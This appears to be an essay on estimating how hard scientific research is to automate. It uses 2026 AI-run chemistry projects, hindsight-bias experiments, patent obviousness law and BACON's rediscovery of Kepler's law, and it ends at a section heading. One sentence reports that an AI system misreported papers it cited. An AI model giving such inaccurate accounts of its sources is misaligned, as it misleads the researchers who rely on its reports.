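# Estimating How Hard Scientific Research Is to Automate, and Forecasting What AI Will Discover

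## What is being estimated, and for what purpose

Estimating how hard scientific research is to automate means judging what ability, information, equipment and time an AI system would need to do work that scientists now do. Forecasts of AI discoveries depend on this judgement. For example, a predicted date for AI finding new drugs unaided is only as reliable as the estimate of how hard finding drugs is. Nearly all the evidence for these estimates comes from past discoveries, and one from the autumn of 2026 illustrates what that evidence looks like.

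On 2 October Google and Molecule.one, a Polish company with a robotic chemistry laboratory, connected Google's Gemini 4 Argon model to the company's Maria platform, software that plans experiments for the robots and analyses the results. By 1 November they had a new reaction that removes one nitrogen atom from a molecule to link two common building blocks of drugs by a carbon–carbon bond, all in one vessel. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, retold TechCrunch's account of the steps. The researchers asked for valuable new reagents and a one-vessel procedure, and within three days the system produced the idea of removing a nitrogen atom and a detailed plan. Almost all of the first 384 experiments failed, because two ingredients present in nearly all of them reacted badly with each other, which neither the chemists nor the system had foreseen. After chemists found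 the fault, the next round succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts and the last in six of seven.

The scientists' own preprint describes such precise edits as a holy grail of organic chemistry, which suggests the task was very hard. A chemist who reads the sequence above may reply that the system performed about as well as a promising graduate student: it had a sensible idea, wasted its first round and needed people to find out why. Both descriptions fit the facts, but neither supports a prediction about the next reaction, let alone about a problem in biology, unless it specifies who would find the task hard and what help they would have.

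### Difficulty depends on the solver and the resources

How difficult a task is depends on who is solving it and what resources they may use. Suppose p(T, S, R) is the probability that solver S completes task T with resources R, which include time, money, computation, equipment and the information S starts with. The difficulty of T for S is then the least R at which p reaches some chosen level, such as one half. But R has no single size, because it combines different kinds of resources and more of one can make up for less of another (more robots can make up for less insight). To make a usable estimate, we therefore have to choose one resource to measure and hold the others fixed.

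The two rounds of the October project show how much one entry in the bundle can matter. In the first round, about one of 384 experiments worked (0.3%). In the second, 37 of 96 worked (39%), nearly 150 times the rate, with the same model, robots and target. The second round added information, namely the chemists' diagnosis and one working example. The ratio somewhat overstates the effect of the diagnosis, since the second round changed other conditions as well. The first round's failures were also closer to one repeated mistake than to several hundred separate ones. Still, anyone who recorded that the system can do this, but not where the diagnosis came from, would badly misjudge the difficulty.

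The solver also needs to be named carefully. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* advertises a post claiming that Maria predicts reaction outcomes up to three times more accurately than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it is even roughly right, "Gemini found a reaction" credits the wrong solver, because the solver was a general model combined with a specialised one and a laboratory built around them. The laboratory matters a lot, since a task's difficulty for a chemist at a bench differs from its difficulty for the same chemist with Molecule.one's robots. Ian Foster, who co-leads the Autonomous Discovery initiative at Argonne National Laboratory, observes that a person can plan and carry out one experiment at a time but cannot run a thousand at once.

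The order of difficulty of problems is different for machines than for people, though people tend to assume it is the same. For more than two centuries nobody knew who had drawn an album of Canadian landscapes and settlements from 1808, now in Yale University's library. Inc. Russia reports that the historian Mark Humphries put the question to GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 22 minutes to name a probable author, the Viscount de Chabot. An important clue was a footnote in a 2014 dissertation about refugees from the French Revolution. The puzzle was hard for people because no historian of Canada had a reason to read that footnote. That kind of difficulty nearly vanishes for a system that can read almost anything quickly.

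Tuning a reaction is similar, and mostly takes patience and keeping track of many things at once. Timothy Noël of the University of Amsterdam said in 2024 that his group's robot, RoboChem, could optimise the synthesis of ten to twenty molecules in a week, which he thought would take a PhD student several months (quoted in Eurasia Review's *Autonomous Synthesis Robot Uses AI To Speed Up Chemical Discovery*).

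Tasks that are easy for people can also be hard for AI. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities as "jagged" because leading systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. The report came out in February, and particular gaps close fast, but the general point does not depend on which ones remain. Human effort is evidence of how hard a task is for a machine, and often the best available, but the relationship between the two varies from task to task, so somebody has to measure it.

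### The stages of a project, and two kinds of work

"Research" covers very different activities. Researchers choose a question and form the concepts needed to state it, which means deciding what kinds of thing there are and which quantities matter. They then propose hypotheses, design and run tests, and interpret and check the results, which often sends them back to an earlier stage.

Sorting a real project into these stages is harder than it looks. In June 2026 OpenAI and Molecule.one announced that GPT-5.4 and Maria had improved the Chan–Lam coupling, a copper-assisted reaction that medicinal chemists use to attach ring-shaped groups to nitrogen. The mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. In R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, described who did what. GPT-5.4 proposed the topic and the hypothesis that a mild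 oxidant would help. Maria turned the ideas into robot workflows and ran them. GPT-5.4 then reanalysed the data and proposed a second cycle. People wrote the prompts, approved the experiments with minor corrections, repeated representative reactions by hand and wrote the manuscript.

According to that list, the machine chose the question. But OpenAI describes the assignment as improving "one of several important reaction classes", so people had apparently already decided that the project would improve a known reaction, and what would count as improvement. The machine therefore had less to decide than if it had also set the goal and the options.

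Published accounts of the October reaction disagree about whether the system or people did the first stage, and the disagreement is over one sentence in a news story. IT之家 and UA.News, in *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, both follow TechCrunch in saying that the system proposed removing the nitrogen atom. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна, in *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, says the researchers set that goal. The first version is more likely, since Inc. Russia also reports that the scientists let the system choose the direction.

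Two terms, conceptual work and execution, apply across the stages. Conceptual work means deciding which question to ask, which quantities matter and what terms to describe them in. Execution is the work that can proceed once the question and its terms are fixed, such as calculating, coding, searching and running experiments. Execution can be very hard: in the October project, finding out why 384 reactions had failed was execution by this definition, and it was the step where the project most needed its chemists.

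Researchers disagree about where the line between conceptual work and execution falls, and whether there is one. The case against a firm line goes back to BACON, a program by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues that recovered the forms of well-known scientific laws from numerical data by looking for constant ratios, products and differences. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, concludes from BACON that apparently creative reasoning can, at least in restricted domains, be broken down into explicit operations that a machine can perform. If that were true of all scientific reasoning, conceptual work would be execution for which nobody has yet written the procedure.

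The reply is that BACON started from tables of numbers, and somebody had already decided what to measure. King himself lists as unresolved how a machine could change its own representational language and invent concepts its designers never specified. The October reaction doesn't address that problem, because chemists already had the idea of deleting one atom from a molecule's skeleton, called it "skeletal editing", and strongly wanted more of it. On the likelier account, the system chose well among existing concepts, which is modest conceptual work. An estimator can work with a blurred line if they draw it for a particular project at a particular date and record where they drew it.

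How much the conceptual part matters also varies by field. Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, treats finding new molecules as a search and argues that the obstacle to practical impact "is not a lack of ideas". If he is right, a machine that only executes could change molecular chemistry a great deal, but it might do little for a field that is stuck because nobody knows what to measure.

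### Four things that "automating research" can mean

The phrase "automate chemistry" has at least four meanings in common use, and forecasts that use different meanings cannot be compared. If one forecaster expects AI to automate chemistry by 2028 and another says not before 2045, they may still agree about every event in between.

The weakest is assisting a researcher. Google DeepMind (2026) offers individual researchers its Co-Scientist system, which generates and ranks hypotheses. The scientist still runs the project, and the measure is how much faster or better they work.

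Automating a task means that a machine does one defined piece of work without help. AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence, is a famous example. King points out that people typically give such a model the problem, a fixed form for inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success. Even spectacular success at a task doesn't show whether the machine could supply any of these itself.

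Automating a project means going from choosing a question to a checked result without human intervention. Molecule.one describes both of its 2026 results as "near-autonomous", so by its own account they fall short of this. The gap between automating individual tasks and automating a whole project is easy to underestimate. If a system got each of five stages right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent and went uncaught, it would complete 59% of its projects correctly (0.9^5). It would do much better if it noticed and fixed its own errors, and could do worse if early errors spoiled later stages. King argues that machines can do the individual components of science and that the central remaining problem is integrating them.

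Automating a field would mean that machines carry out its projects and also decide which are worth running, so that the field advances without human researchers. No one has done this for any empirical science. Claims about automating projects are often mistaken for claims about automating fields. The Nobel Turing Challenge, for instance, aims for AI systems that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. A machine could meet that goal with a few brilliant projects while people still did most of the science. King judges progress toward the goal to be ahead of schedule, but he led the work on Adam, the robot he credits with the first autonomous discoveries, so he is well informed but hardly neutral.

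### Where AI research stands in December 2026

In chemistry, at least, a system can now take a broad brief, pick a worthwhile target, plan several hundred experiments in half an hour, have robots run them and produce a result that chemists consider worth publishing. The October project made 52 compounds, according to Inc. Russia, and 39 of them have no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. The method has not been tested in industry. People still supplied the brief, adjusted the plan, diagnosed the failure and ran their own checks, and IT之家 reports that the system misreported papers it cited. People and the system also shared the work on the 1808 album, which involved no robots. The model named the artist, and Humphries then requested the documents and found a diary entry of 18 June 1808 describing one of the drawings. Results on open mathematical problems have gone further, partly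 because a proof can be checked without a laboratory. These cases suggest that the best systems can carry out most stages of some projects, while people set the task, check the result and step in when something fails. The chemistry project and the album are both successes that somebody had reason to publicise, so they show what is possible but not how often systems succeed. Molecule.one announced its reaction on 30 November, and other laboratories have had little time to repeat it.

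### Who needs the estimate, and what errors cost

Molecule.one is betting on an estimate of this kind. Byrski told TechCrunch that the company designed its laboratory with AI models as the main users. That idea sounds reasonable now but sounded outlandish four years ago. A laboratory that overestimates the difficulty of automation skips that investment and falls behind. One that underestimates it buys robots for a single step and then finds that the neighbouring steps have become the bottleneck, as Byrski says happens in existing laboratories. If the companies that train the models overestimate the difficulty, their systems could acquire dangerous scientific skills before the safeguards are ready. If they are too cautious, they delay their own work and medicines that might have reached people sooner.

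Funders have to choose between training people and buying computing time, which work on different timescales. A doctoral student who starts now will finish around 2030. If AI can supply the student's skills cheaply by then, the funder will have wasted several years of the student's life. But if the funder stops training students and AI stops improving, the field will lose people it cannot quickly replace.

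Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. An estimate of difficulty doesn't resolve the dilemma, but a government can use it to judge roughly how long it can safely wait. Because forecasters supply numbers to all of these users, a forecaster who is vague about the four meanings does damage well beyond their own score.

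The two errors are rarely equally harmful, so users need a range rather than a single best guess, and an explanation of what would change that range.

Forecasting what AI will discover takes several steps, and their order matters. An estimator first corrects for hindsight, then separates the conceptual work in past discoveries from the rest. The next step is to run experiments, such as giving a machine only what people knew before a discovery to see whether it makes the discovery, and rating open problems before anyone solves them. Tasks that people can already do can be compared by how long they take skilled people. Where research can't be broken down into such tasks, the estimator has to judge how many ideas are missing, or argue from computation, data and the example of evolution. The estimator can convert difficulty into a pace of research only after these steps, and then use that pace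 to make a forecast that events can prove wrong.

Hindsight distorts the evidence for everything that follows, so this section discusses it first. Noël had worked on light-driven reactions for more than a decade, and RoboChem still produced results he could not have predicted, though he could see the logic once he had them.

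## Correcting for hindsight when judging past discoveries

People who know the answer to a problem tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee, which psychologists call hindsight bias. The bias affects estimates of how hard research is to automate, because estimators usually judge a discovery with the finished paper in front of them. If the paper makes the discovery look like a few sensible steps, a machine that can take such steps seems nearly able to make it. Psychologists have measured the bias since the 1970s. Patent examiners have struggled with it for longer, because they have to decide whether an invention would have been obvious before anyone made it.

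### The founding experiments

Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave students a 150-word account of an event they knew little about, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students also saw four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read nothing about how the war ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, so most of the endings were false. Everyone then used the passage to estimate how likely each outcome had been.

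Students who read no ending rated a British victory 33.8% likely on average, while students who read that the British had won rated it 57.2% likely. False endings had the same effect. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different events, and participants rated the reported outcome as more likely in all 24 comparisons. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. The odds roughly doubled, and the least expected outcomes had the largest proportional increases.

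Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be reasonable. Someone who has seen four wars exactly like this one, two of them won by the Gurkhas, should move from 50% to something like 60% after learning that the Gurkhas won a fifth. The mistake is thinking one would have said 60% all along. Fischhoff tested for this by telling another class an ending and asking them to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. When he asked students to guess how people who did not know the ending had answered, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Trying to ignore the outcome removed at most a fifth of its effect, and neither reduction was statistically significant.

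Paul Slovic and Fischhoff extended this to scientific results in 1977. They described studies to readers, such as one testing whether blood from a rat that had just given birth would make a virgin rat behave like a mother. Across Slovic and Fischhoff's three experiments, readers who knew a study's first result thought it more predictable than readers who did not. The effect shrank when readers had to consider how the research could have turned out otherwise.

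The experiments closest to judging a discovery come from patent law. In *Patently Non-Obvious*, Mandel (2006) gave mock jurors the background to a real invention and the problem its inventor faced. One inventor wanted to teach baseball pitching without a coach, and patented a ball with the finger positions marked on it. Of the jurors who had not seen the answer, 24% thought a solution would be obvious, against 76% of those who had. For a salty-tasting fishing lure, the figures were 23% and 59%. Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016) pools the baseball result with a repeat of the same study, which gives 34% and 71%, and reports the lure figure for jurors who had seen the answer as 54% instead of 59%. Both gaps remain large with these later figures.

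### How solid the evidence is

Replications of Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science group's atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues repeated the "answer as if you did not know" experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 73% of people who don't. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025, who were also looking for a link with symptoms of depression, found no reliable effect. Seda's group concluded that the original has low replicability.

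Three replications can't outweigh the rest of the literature, even though that literature is biased by journals' preference for positive results. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham combined 122 studies in 1991 and found a small average effect, a correlation of about 0.17. Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies in 2004 and found an average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations. Hindsight bias is very probably real and usually modest. Mandel's much larger effects may come from the kind of judgement he asked for, or from how he asked.

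Lunney and Johnson (2012) argue in *Not So Obvious After All* that much of the hindsight effect Mandel found came from how he asked the question. He asked one group whether *a* solution was obvious and the other whether *this* solution was. He also gave the jurors so little background that the answer was the only thing they could easily understand. In Lunney and Johnson's own test, which used an improved toothbrush, 48% of students who hadn't seen the solution thought one was obvious, compared with 70% of those who had. A third group saw four candidate designs and was told that one of them had worked, but not which one. Only 38% of that group called the real solution obvious. But in a fourth group, who wrote down their own ideas before seeing the same four designs, 58% did.

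Lunney and Johnson conclude that people without technical training overestimate how hard inventions are, and that knowing the answer may simply correct this. They may be right, but their experiment is too weak to show it. The difference between 38% and 58% could be chance (p = 0.07). They also had no group that attempted the problem without seeing any candidate designs, so they can't separate the effect of trying from the effect of seeing answers.

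Their stronger objection is that a bias is a departure from the truth, and nobody knows what percentage of people *should* have found the marked baseball obvious. They also point out that outcomes are informative. If a researcher expected a problem to take years and solved it in a week, it was easier than it looked. An estimator should use that information, but knowing the outcome becomes a problem when the estimator tries to reconstruct what people could have seen beforehand.

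### How the outcome changes the judgement

The bias probably begins with memory. Fischhoff suggests that as soon as people hear an outcome, they merge it with everything else they know about the event, without noticing. In one study, he and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probability of possible events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they asked them to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

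Knowing the outcome also changes which facts seem important. The passage about the Gurkhas mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read no ending rated the relevance of this fact at 4.28 out of 7, while those who read that the British won rated it at 5.78, presumably because caution now seemed to explain the victory. A scientist's account of a discovery often has the same flaw, since it emphasizes the clues that led to the discovery.

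The dead ends then drop out of view. Fischhoff compares this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where one could have got lost. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Hindsight bias*, argues that preventing the Challenger disaster would have meant acting on every warning that looked as serious as the one about the O-rings. In research, suppose fifty leads look equally good and each takes a month to check. A researcher who checks them in random order needs 25.5 months on average to reach the right one, but someone who reads the paper afterwards sees one month of work. In the October chemistry project, none of the chemists checked for the fault that spoiled the first 384 reactions, though it now looks like something a careful chemist would have checked for.

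The last step, and the hardest to undo, is that people now see the problem in terms of the solution. Lunney and Johnson give the example of *Graham v. John Deere*, a 1966 Supreme Court case about a plough that broke less often in stony ground. When the inventor rearranged the parts, nobody fully understood why the new arrangement worked better. On appeal, his lawyer proposed that it let the shank flex freely along its whole length. The Court took free flexing as the goal and ruled that any skilled person who wanted it would "immediately see" what to do, but the insight was to want the shank to flex. The Court made this mistake even though it warned against hindsight later in the same opinion.

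Experts are especially prone to hindsight bias when they judge what other people could have seen. Mandel's 2016 article describes an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythms of well-known tunes. The tappers, who could hear the melody in their heads, expected listeners to name half the tunes, but the listeners named 3%.

### Judging a task too easy because a machine did it, or too hard because few tried

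People can change their opinion of a task more when a machine succeeds at it than when a person does. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, noticed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. People call this the "AI effect".

It is sometimes reasonable to decide that a task was easier than it seemed after a machine does it. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by examining enormous numbers of positions. This showed that chess could be played well without general intelligence, and anyone who had thought otherwise should have changed their mind. But it would be hindsight bias to conclude that chess had always been obviously mechanical, or that building the machine was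 easy, since the project that became Deep Blue had taken about twelve years. Estimators who reclassify every task as easy once a machine does it will never learn anything from machines' successes, because they will always conclude that machines have done only easy tasks.

One check is to ask critics, before the result is known, what a machine would have to do to impress them and what method it would have to use. If they say in advance that it mustn't just search, for example, they can fairly complain later that it did.

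The opposite error is to judge a problem's difficulty by its age. A problem that has been open for fifty years may have received only two person-months of work, while one that has been open for three years may have received 120 person-years, if forty researchers worked on it full time. Some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős proved easy once somebody looked at them properly.

Patent lawyers meet the same difficulty with "long-felt need", the argument that an invention can't have been obvious if an industry had wanted it for years. Mandel, in *The Non-Obvious Problem* (2008), accepts the argument only if people had identified the need, and skilled people had the time and resources to work on it and had thought about it seriously. These conditions also apply well to open scientific problems, and many problems with a reputation for difficulty would fail one of them.

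### Foresight fails too

Experts of the time were often badly wrong about how hard a problem was, so their judgments are not a safe replacement for hindsight. Around 1920, the mathematician David Hilbert is said to have ranked three famous problems by difficulty in a lecture at Göttingen. He hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He thought the youngest people in the room might live to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for any whole number n above 2. He thought nobody present would see a proof that 2 to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

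Rodion Kuzmin proved the third result, which Hilbert had expected to come last, in 1930 by extending a method of Aleksandr Gelfond's. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis, which Hilbert had expected to be proved first, is still open.

The source deserves some caution. The story comes from Carl Ludwig Siegel, who was in the audience, and Constance Reid published it in her 1970 biography of Hilbert, half a century after the lecture. Siegel worked on transcendental numbers himself, so when he told the story he knew how the ranking had turned out. Even if he remembered it perfectly, the ranking is weak evidence. Three problems can be solved in six orders, so a random ranking would be exactly backwards one time in six.

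Eliezer Yudkowsky collected similar stories about inventors in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he ran one in 1942. Yudkowsky argued that if the people about to succeed could not tell they were close, then a feeling among AI researchers that human-level AI is decades off is weak evidence about when it will arrive.

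The rest of Yudkowsky's argument is about how groups react. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, 75% of people alone in a room reported smoke coming in, but only 10% did when they were with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky did not expect any event to do the same for AI.

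These examples were selected, so they may not be representative. People retell Wilbur Wright's prediction that flight was fifty years away because he then flew, and nobody keeps a list of the inventors who made similar predictions and were right. Some famous predictions were too optimistic, such as Herbert Simon's in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The Wright story also relies on Wilbur's own memory, from a speech he gave in 1908. These cases therefore show that an expert close to success can badly misjudge how far away it is, but measuring how often this happens would require a set of predictions chosen before the results came in.

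Lukas Gloor, who writes about AI risk, thinks the fire alarm essay was wrong in at least one key respect, because ChatGPT gave many people who had not been following AI a direct sense of where it was heading, and public concern became much more acceptable. He grants that Yudkowsky was partly right, since experts still disagree about whether all of them take short timelines seriously. Gloor also feels that he could have seen the ChatGPT moment coming, but admits that this may be hindsight bias.

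### What patent examiners do

Patent offices have had to develop procedures to guard against hindsight. Under American law, an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious, before the filing date, to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", a competent practitioner in the field. In *Graham*, the Supreme Court told decision-makers to first establish what practitioners already knew, how the invention differed from it, and how skilled ordinary practitioners were. Only then should they decide whether the invention was obvious. They may also consider outside evidence, such as failed attempts by others.

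The appeals court that hears most patent cases added a stricter rule, under which an examiner who said that an invention merely combined two known things had to point to some teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine them. In 2007, in *KSR v. Teleflex*, the Supreme Court rejected a rigid use of this rule, partly because it thought the appeals court was too afraid of hindsight. The American examiners' manual, which Mondaq's *That Invention Is Not Obvious* criticises, still lets examiners reconstruct an invention step by step from older work, provided they use only what ordinary practitioners knew at the time and nothing they learned solely from the application. This condition is sensible, but it requires examiners to set aside what they have since learned, which Fischhoff's students could not do.

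Mandel tested the *Graham* steps, the stricter rule and explicit warnings about hindsight on his mock jurors, and none of them reduced the bias significantly. Professional experience seems to help a little. *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (Zura, 2006) reports, citing Mandel's paper, that judges were as prone to the bias as jurors, while examiners did about 0.2 standard deviations better. Juries that deliberated together did no better than people answering alone. Participants who called an invention obvious after seeing it were also more confident than those who had not seen it, so confidence doesn't show that someone has avoided the bias.

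Tan (2022) looked for hindsight bias in real patent applications by studying applicants' written objections to obviousness rejections and the cases in which examiners then changed their minds. Tan argues that examiners are more likely to overestimate obviousness when inventors move into technology less familiar to them. If so, people will tend to underrate discoveries that connect distant fields, which a widely read AI system might be well placed to make.

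### A correction procedure

Telling people to avoid hindsight does very little. Yudkowsky's post describes a 1995 experiment in which Kamin and Rachlinski asked people to judge a city's failure to guard against a flood. Among people who knew only what the city had known, 24% said the risk called for precautions. Among those who knew that the flood had happened, 57% called the city negligent. When people were also told to avoid hindsight, 56% still called it negligent.

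Subtracting a fixed amount afterwards is no better. Mondaq's article suggests lowering an examiner's estimate by about 18 points, so that a claim that looks 51% likely to be obvious becomes 33%. But hindsight raised estimates by anywhere from 3.6 to 23.4 points in Fischhoff's comparisons, and an estimator cannot know where in that range their own case falls. Changing what the judges know and what question they answer works better.

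An estimator should first look for judgements that people recorded before the problem was solved. Dated grant proposals, lists of open problems and surveys are all useful, but memories are not reliable enough, as the study of Nixon's trips showed. The records will contain errors like Hilbert's, so an estimator should collect many of them, including predictions about problems that are still unsolved.

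Where no such record exists, an estimator can ask skilled people who do not know the outcome. Smart & Biggar's *Avoiding the hindsight trap in the context of a patent obviousness analysis* describes sequential unmasking, a method proposed by the English judge Lord Justice Arnold. Experts first describe the general knowledge in their field, then read the earlier work and say what steps they would take to solve the problem. They see the patent only after that. Mandel (2007), in *Patently Non-Obvious II*, similarly recommends splitting the obviousness decision at the patent office. The experiments support the principle, since their uninformed groups also judged without knowing the outcome, but sequential unmasking itself still needs a proper trial. It also fails for famous discoveries such as the structure of DNA, which every competent biologist already knows. For those, researchers have begun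 to use language models trained only on older text.

All the judges should see the alternatives that were plausible at the time. This step has the best direct evidence. In Slovic and Fischhoff's experiments, considering other results reduced the bias. In Lunney and Johnson's study, people who saw four designs also rated the real one no more obvious than people who had seen no design did. A few alternatives are enough. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in 2002 that asking people for ten made the bias worse, apparently because people struggled to think of so many and took the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

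An example with invented numbers shows how these steps fit together. Suppose an estimator wants to know how hard it was to think of the nitrogen-removing reaction in September 2026. They recruit thirty chemists who have not heard of it and give them the same brief, literature and shuffled list of six plausible approaches. Fifteen of them also learn which approach worked. Everyone estimates the chance that each approach would have succeeded. If the uninformed chemists give the approach that worked a 15% chance on average and the informed ones give it 30%, the estimator uses 15%. The informed group's odds are about 2.4 times as high, which measures how much hindsight would have distorted the answer. Because both groups answer the same question about the same list, Lunney and Johnson's complaint about wording does not apply. The list still gives the chemists some help because it includes the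 right answer, so a harder version would ask them to write their own.

Finally, an estimator should count both the people who succeeded and the people who failed. Independent discovery is a useful sign that a step was within reach. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in 1922, including calculus and natural selection. Hilbert's "impossible" problem is another, since Gelfond and Theodor Schneider separately solved its general form in 1934. Suppose λ is the average number of teams that would make a discovery independently before hearing of it, and that the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events. Given that at least one team succeeds, the chance that a second does too is about 10% if λ is 0.2 and 69% if λ is 2. Finding a second, truly independent discoverer therefore raises the odds of the easier case over the harder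 one about sevenfold.

When several teams are credited with the same discovery, that suggests it was within reach, but only if they really worked separately and found the same thing. Historians looking back may give one name to two different ideas, which is another effect of hindsight. A second discovery also doesn't show how hard it was to do the earlier work that both teams relied on. If only one team made a discovery, the problem may have been hard, or nobody else may have been interested.

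Failed attempts help to tell these apart, but people rarely record them. Even in patent cases, where the inventor has a strong incentive to look for them, only 12% of reported decisions had evidence of earlier failures, according to Mandel's 2008 article. If six research groups each spent a year on a problem and one of them solved it at the end, the best single estimate is one success per six group-years. But that estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one success. If groups succeed at a constant rate, the 90% range is from about 2 to about 117 group-years per success.

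## Separating the conceptual work from the rest of a discovery

Correcting for hindsight better shows how foreseeable a discovery was as a whole, but not which part was hard. Johannes Kepler first tried to relate the planets' orbital periods to their distances from the Sun in the 1590s, and he found the law connecting them in 1618. In the 1970s a simple computer program found the same law from a short table of numbers, and some students later did so in a laboratory. Since the program and the students were presumably not better scientists than Kepler, they must have skipped something that took him most of those years.

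An input audit identifies which parts of a discovery a system skipped. The auditor lists the data the system received, the variables those data record, the notation available for expressing an answer, the question, the tools, any hints (including the fact that an answer exists), and the stopping rule, which is the test for whether the system has finished. For each item, the auditor asks who supplied it and whether the original discoverer had to find it. If people gave the system something the discoverer had to find, the system skipped that part of the work. It loses no credit for items that the discoverer also inherited.

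### BACON and Kepler's third law

Kepler's third law states that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. BACON, a program by Langley, Simon and colleagues, finds this law with three rules, described in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988). If two quantities rise together, BACON divides one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. If a quantity stays nearly constant, BACON proposes that it is always constant. BACON treats each new ratio or product like an original measurement, so it can apply the rules again to its own results.

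Three planets are enough to see the rules work. D is a planet's distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1, and P is its orbital period in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so BACON forms D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. That quantity rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies D²/P by D/P and gets D³/P², which is nearly the same for all three planets. BACON finds the law after forming only three new quantities.

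The three values differ by about 0.3%, mostly because the inputs are rounded. A program that required agreement to 0.1% would have rejected the law and kept multiplying.

In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) show BACON finding the same constant, 7.50 in their units, for each of six planets. For the five planets other than the Earth, the printed distances and periods fit a constant of exactly 7.5 to within six parts in a million. The real Jupiter departs from the simple law by nearly one part in a thousand, because it is heavy enough to move the Sun, so somebody probably calculated one column from the other. Simon and his co-authors introduce the table only as data that Kepler might have gathered and do not claim that it records real observations, but BACON had no observational errors to deal with in this example.

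The full audit looks like this:

| Input | What BACON received | Did Kepler have to find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One distance and one period per planet, almost free of error | Partly: astronomers already had good periods, and distances followed from Copernicus's model, but Kepler improved the orbits |
| Variables | Distance and period, and nothing else | He had to pick them from everything astronomers knew about the planets |
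| Notation | Decimal numbers, products and ratios | Mostly not, though he worked with proportions instead of modern algebra |
| Question | Find a combination that stays constant | Yes |
| Tools | The three rules | He had ordinary mathematics and had to choose his own methods |
| Hints | The table contains a law simple enough for the rules to reach | Yes: nobody could assure him that there was one |
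| Stopping rule | Stop when the values are nearly equal | Yes: he had to decide what counted as agreement |

The table does not count entirely against BACON, because Kepler also inherited the column for distance from the Sun. An astronomer who followed Ptolemy and put the Earth at the centre had no such column. Creating it took a large piece of conceptual work, which Copernicus did decades before Kepler was born. Kepler's own conceptual contribution was to suspect that distance and period obeyed a common rule, and to keep looking for a precise one without knowing whether it existed. In BACON's case, the programmers supplied both the suspicion and the decision to keep looking.

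BACON deserves less credit for another of its successes, Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it passes from one medium into another, such as from air into water. Simon and his co-authors mention that they gave BACON the sines of the angles. By entering sines instead of angles, the programmers did nearly all of the work of finding the law. For light entering water at 20, 40 and 60 degrees, the angles inside the water are about 14.9, 28.8 and 40.5 degrees. The ratio of the angles drifts from 1.35 to 1.48, and no chain of products and ratios will make it constant, but the ratio of the sines is 1.33 every time. Ptolemy tabulated such angles in the second century, and as far as historians know, nobody found the sine rule until roughly eight hundred years later.

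### What the critics and Simon's side each establish

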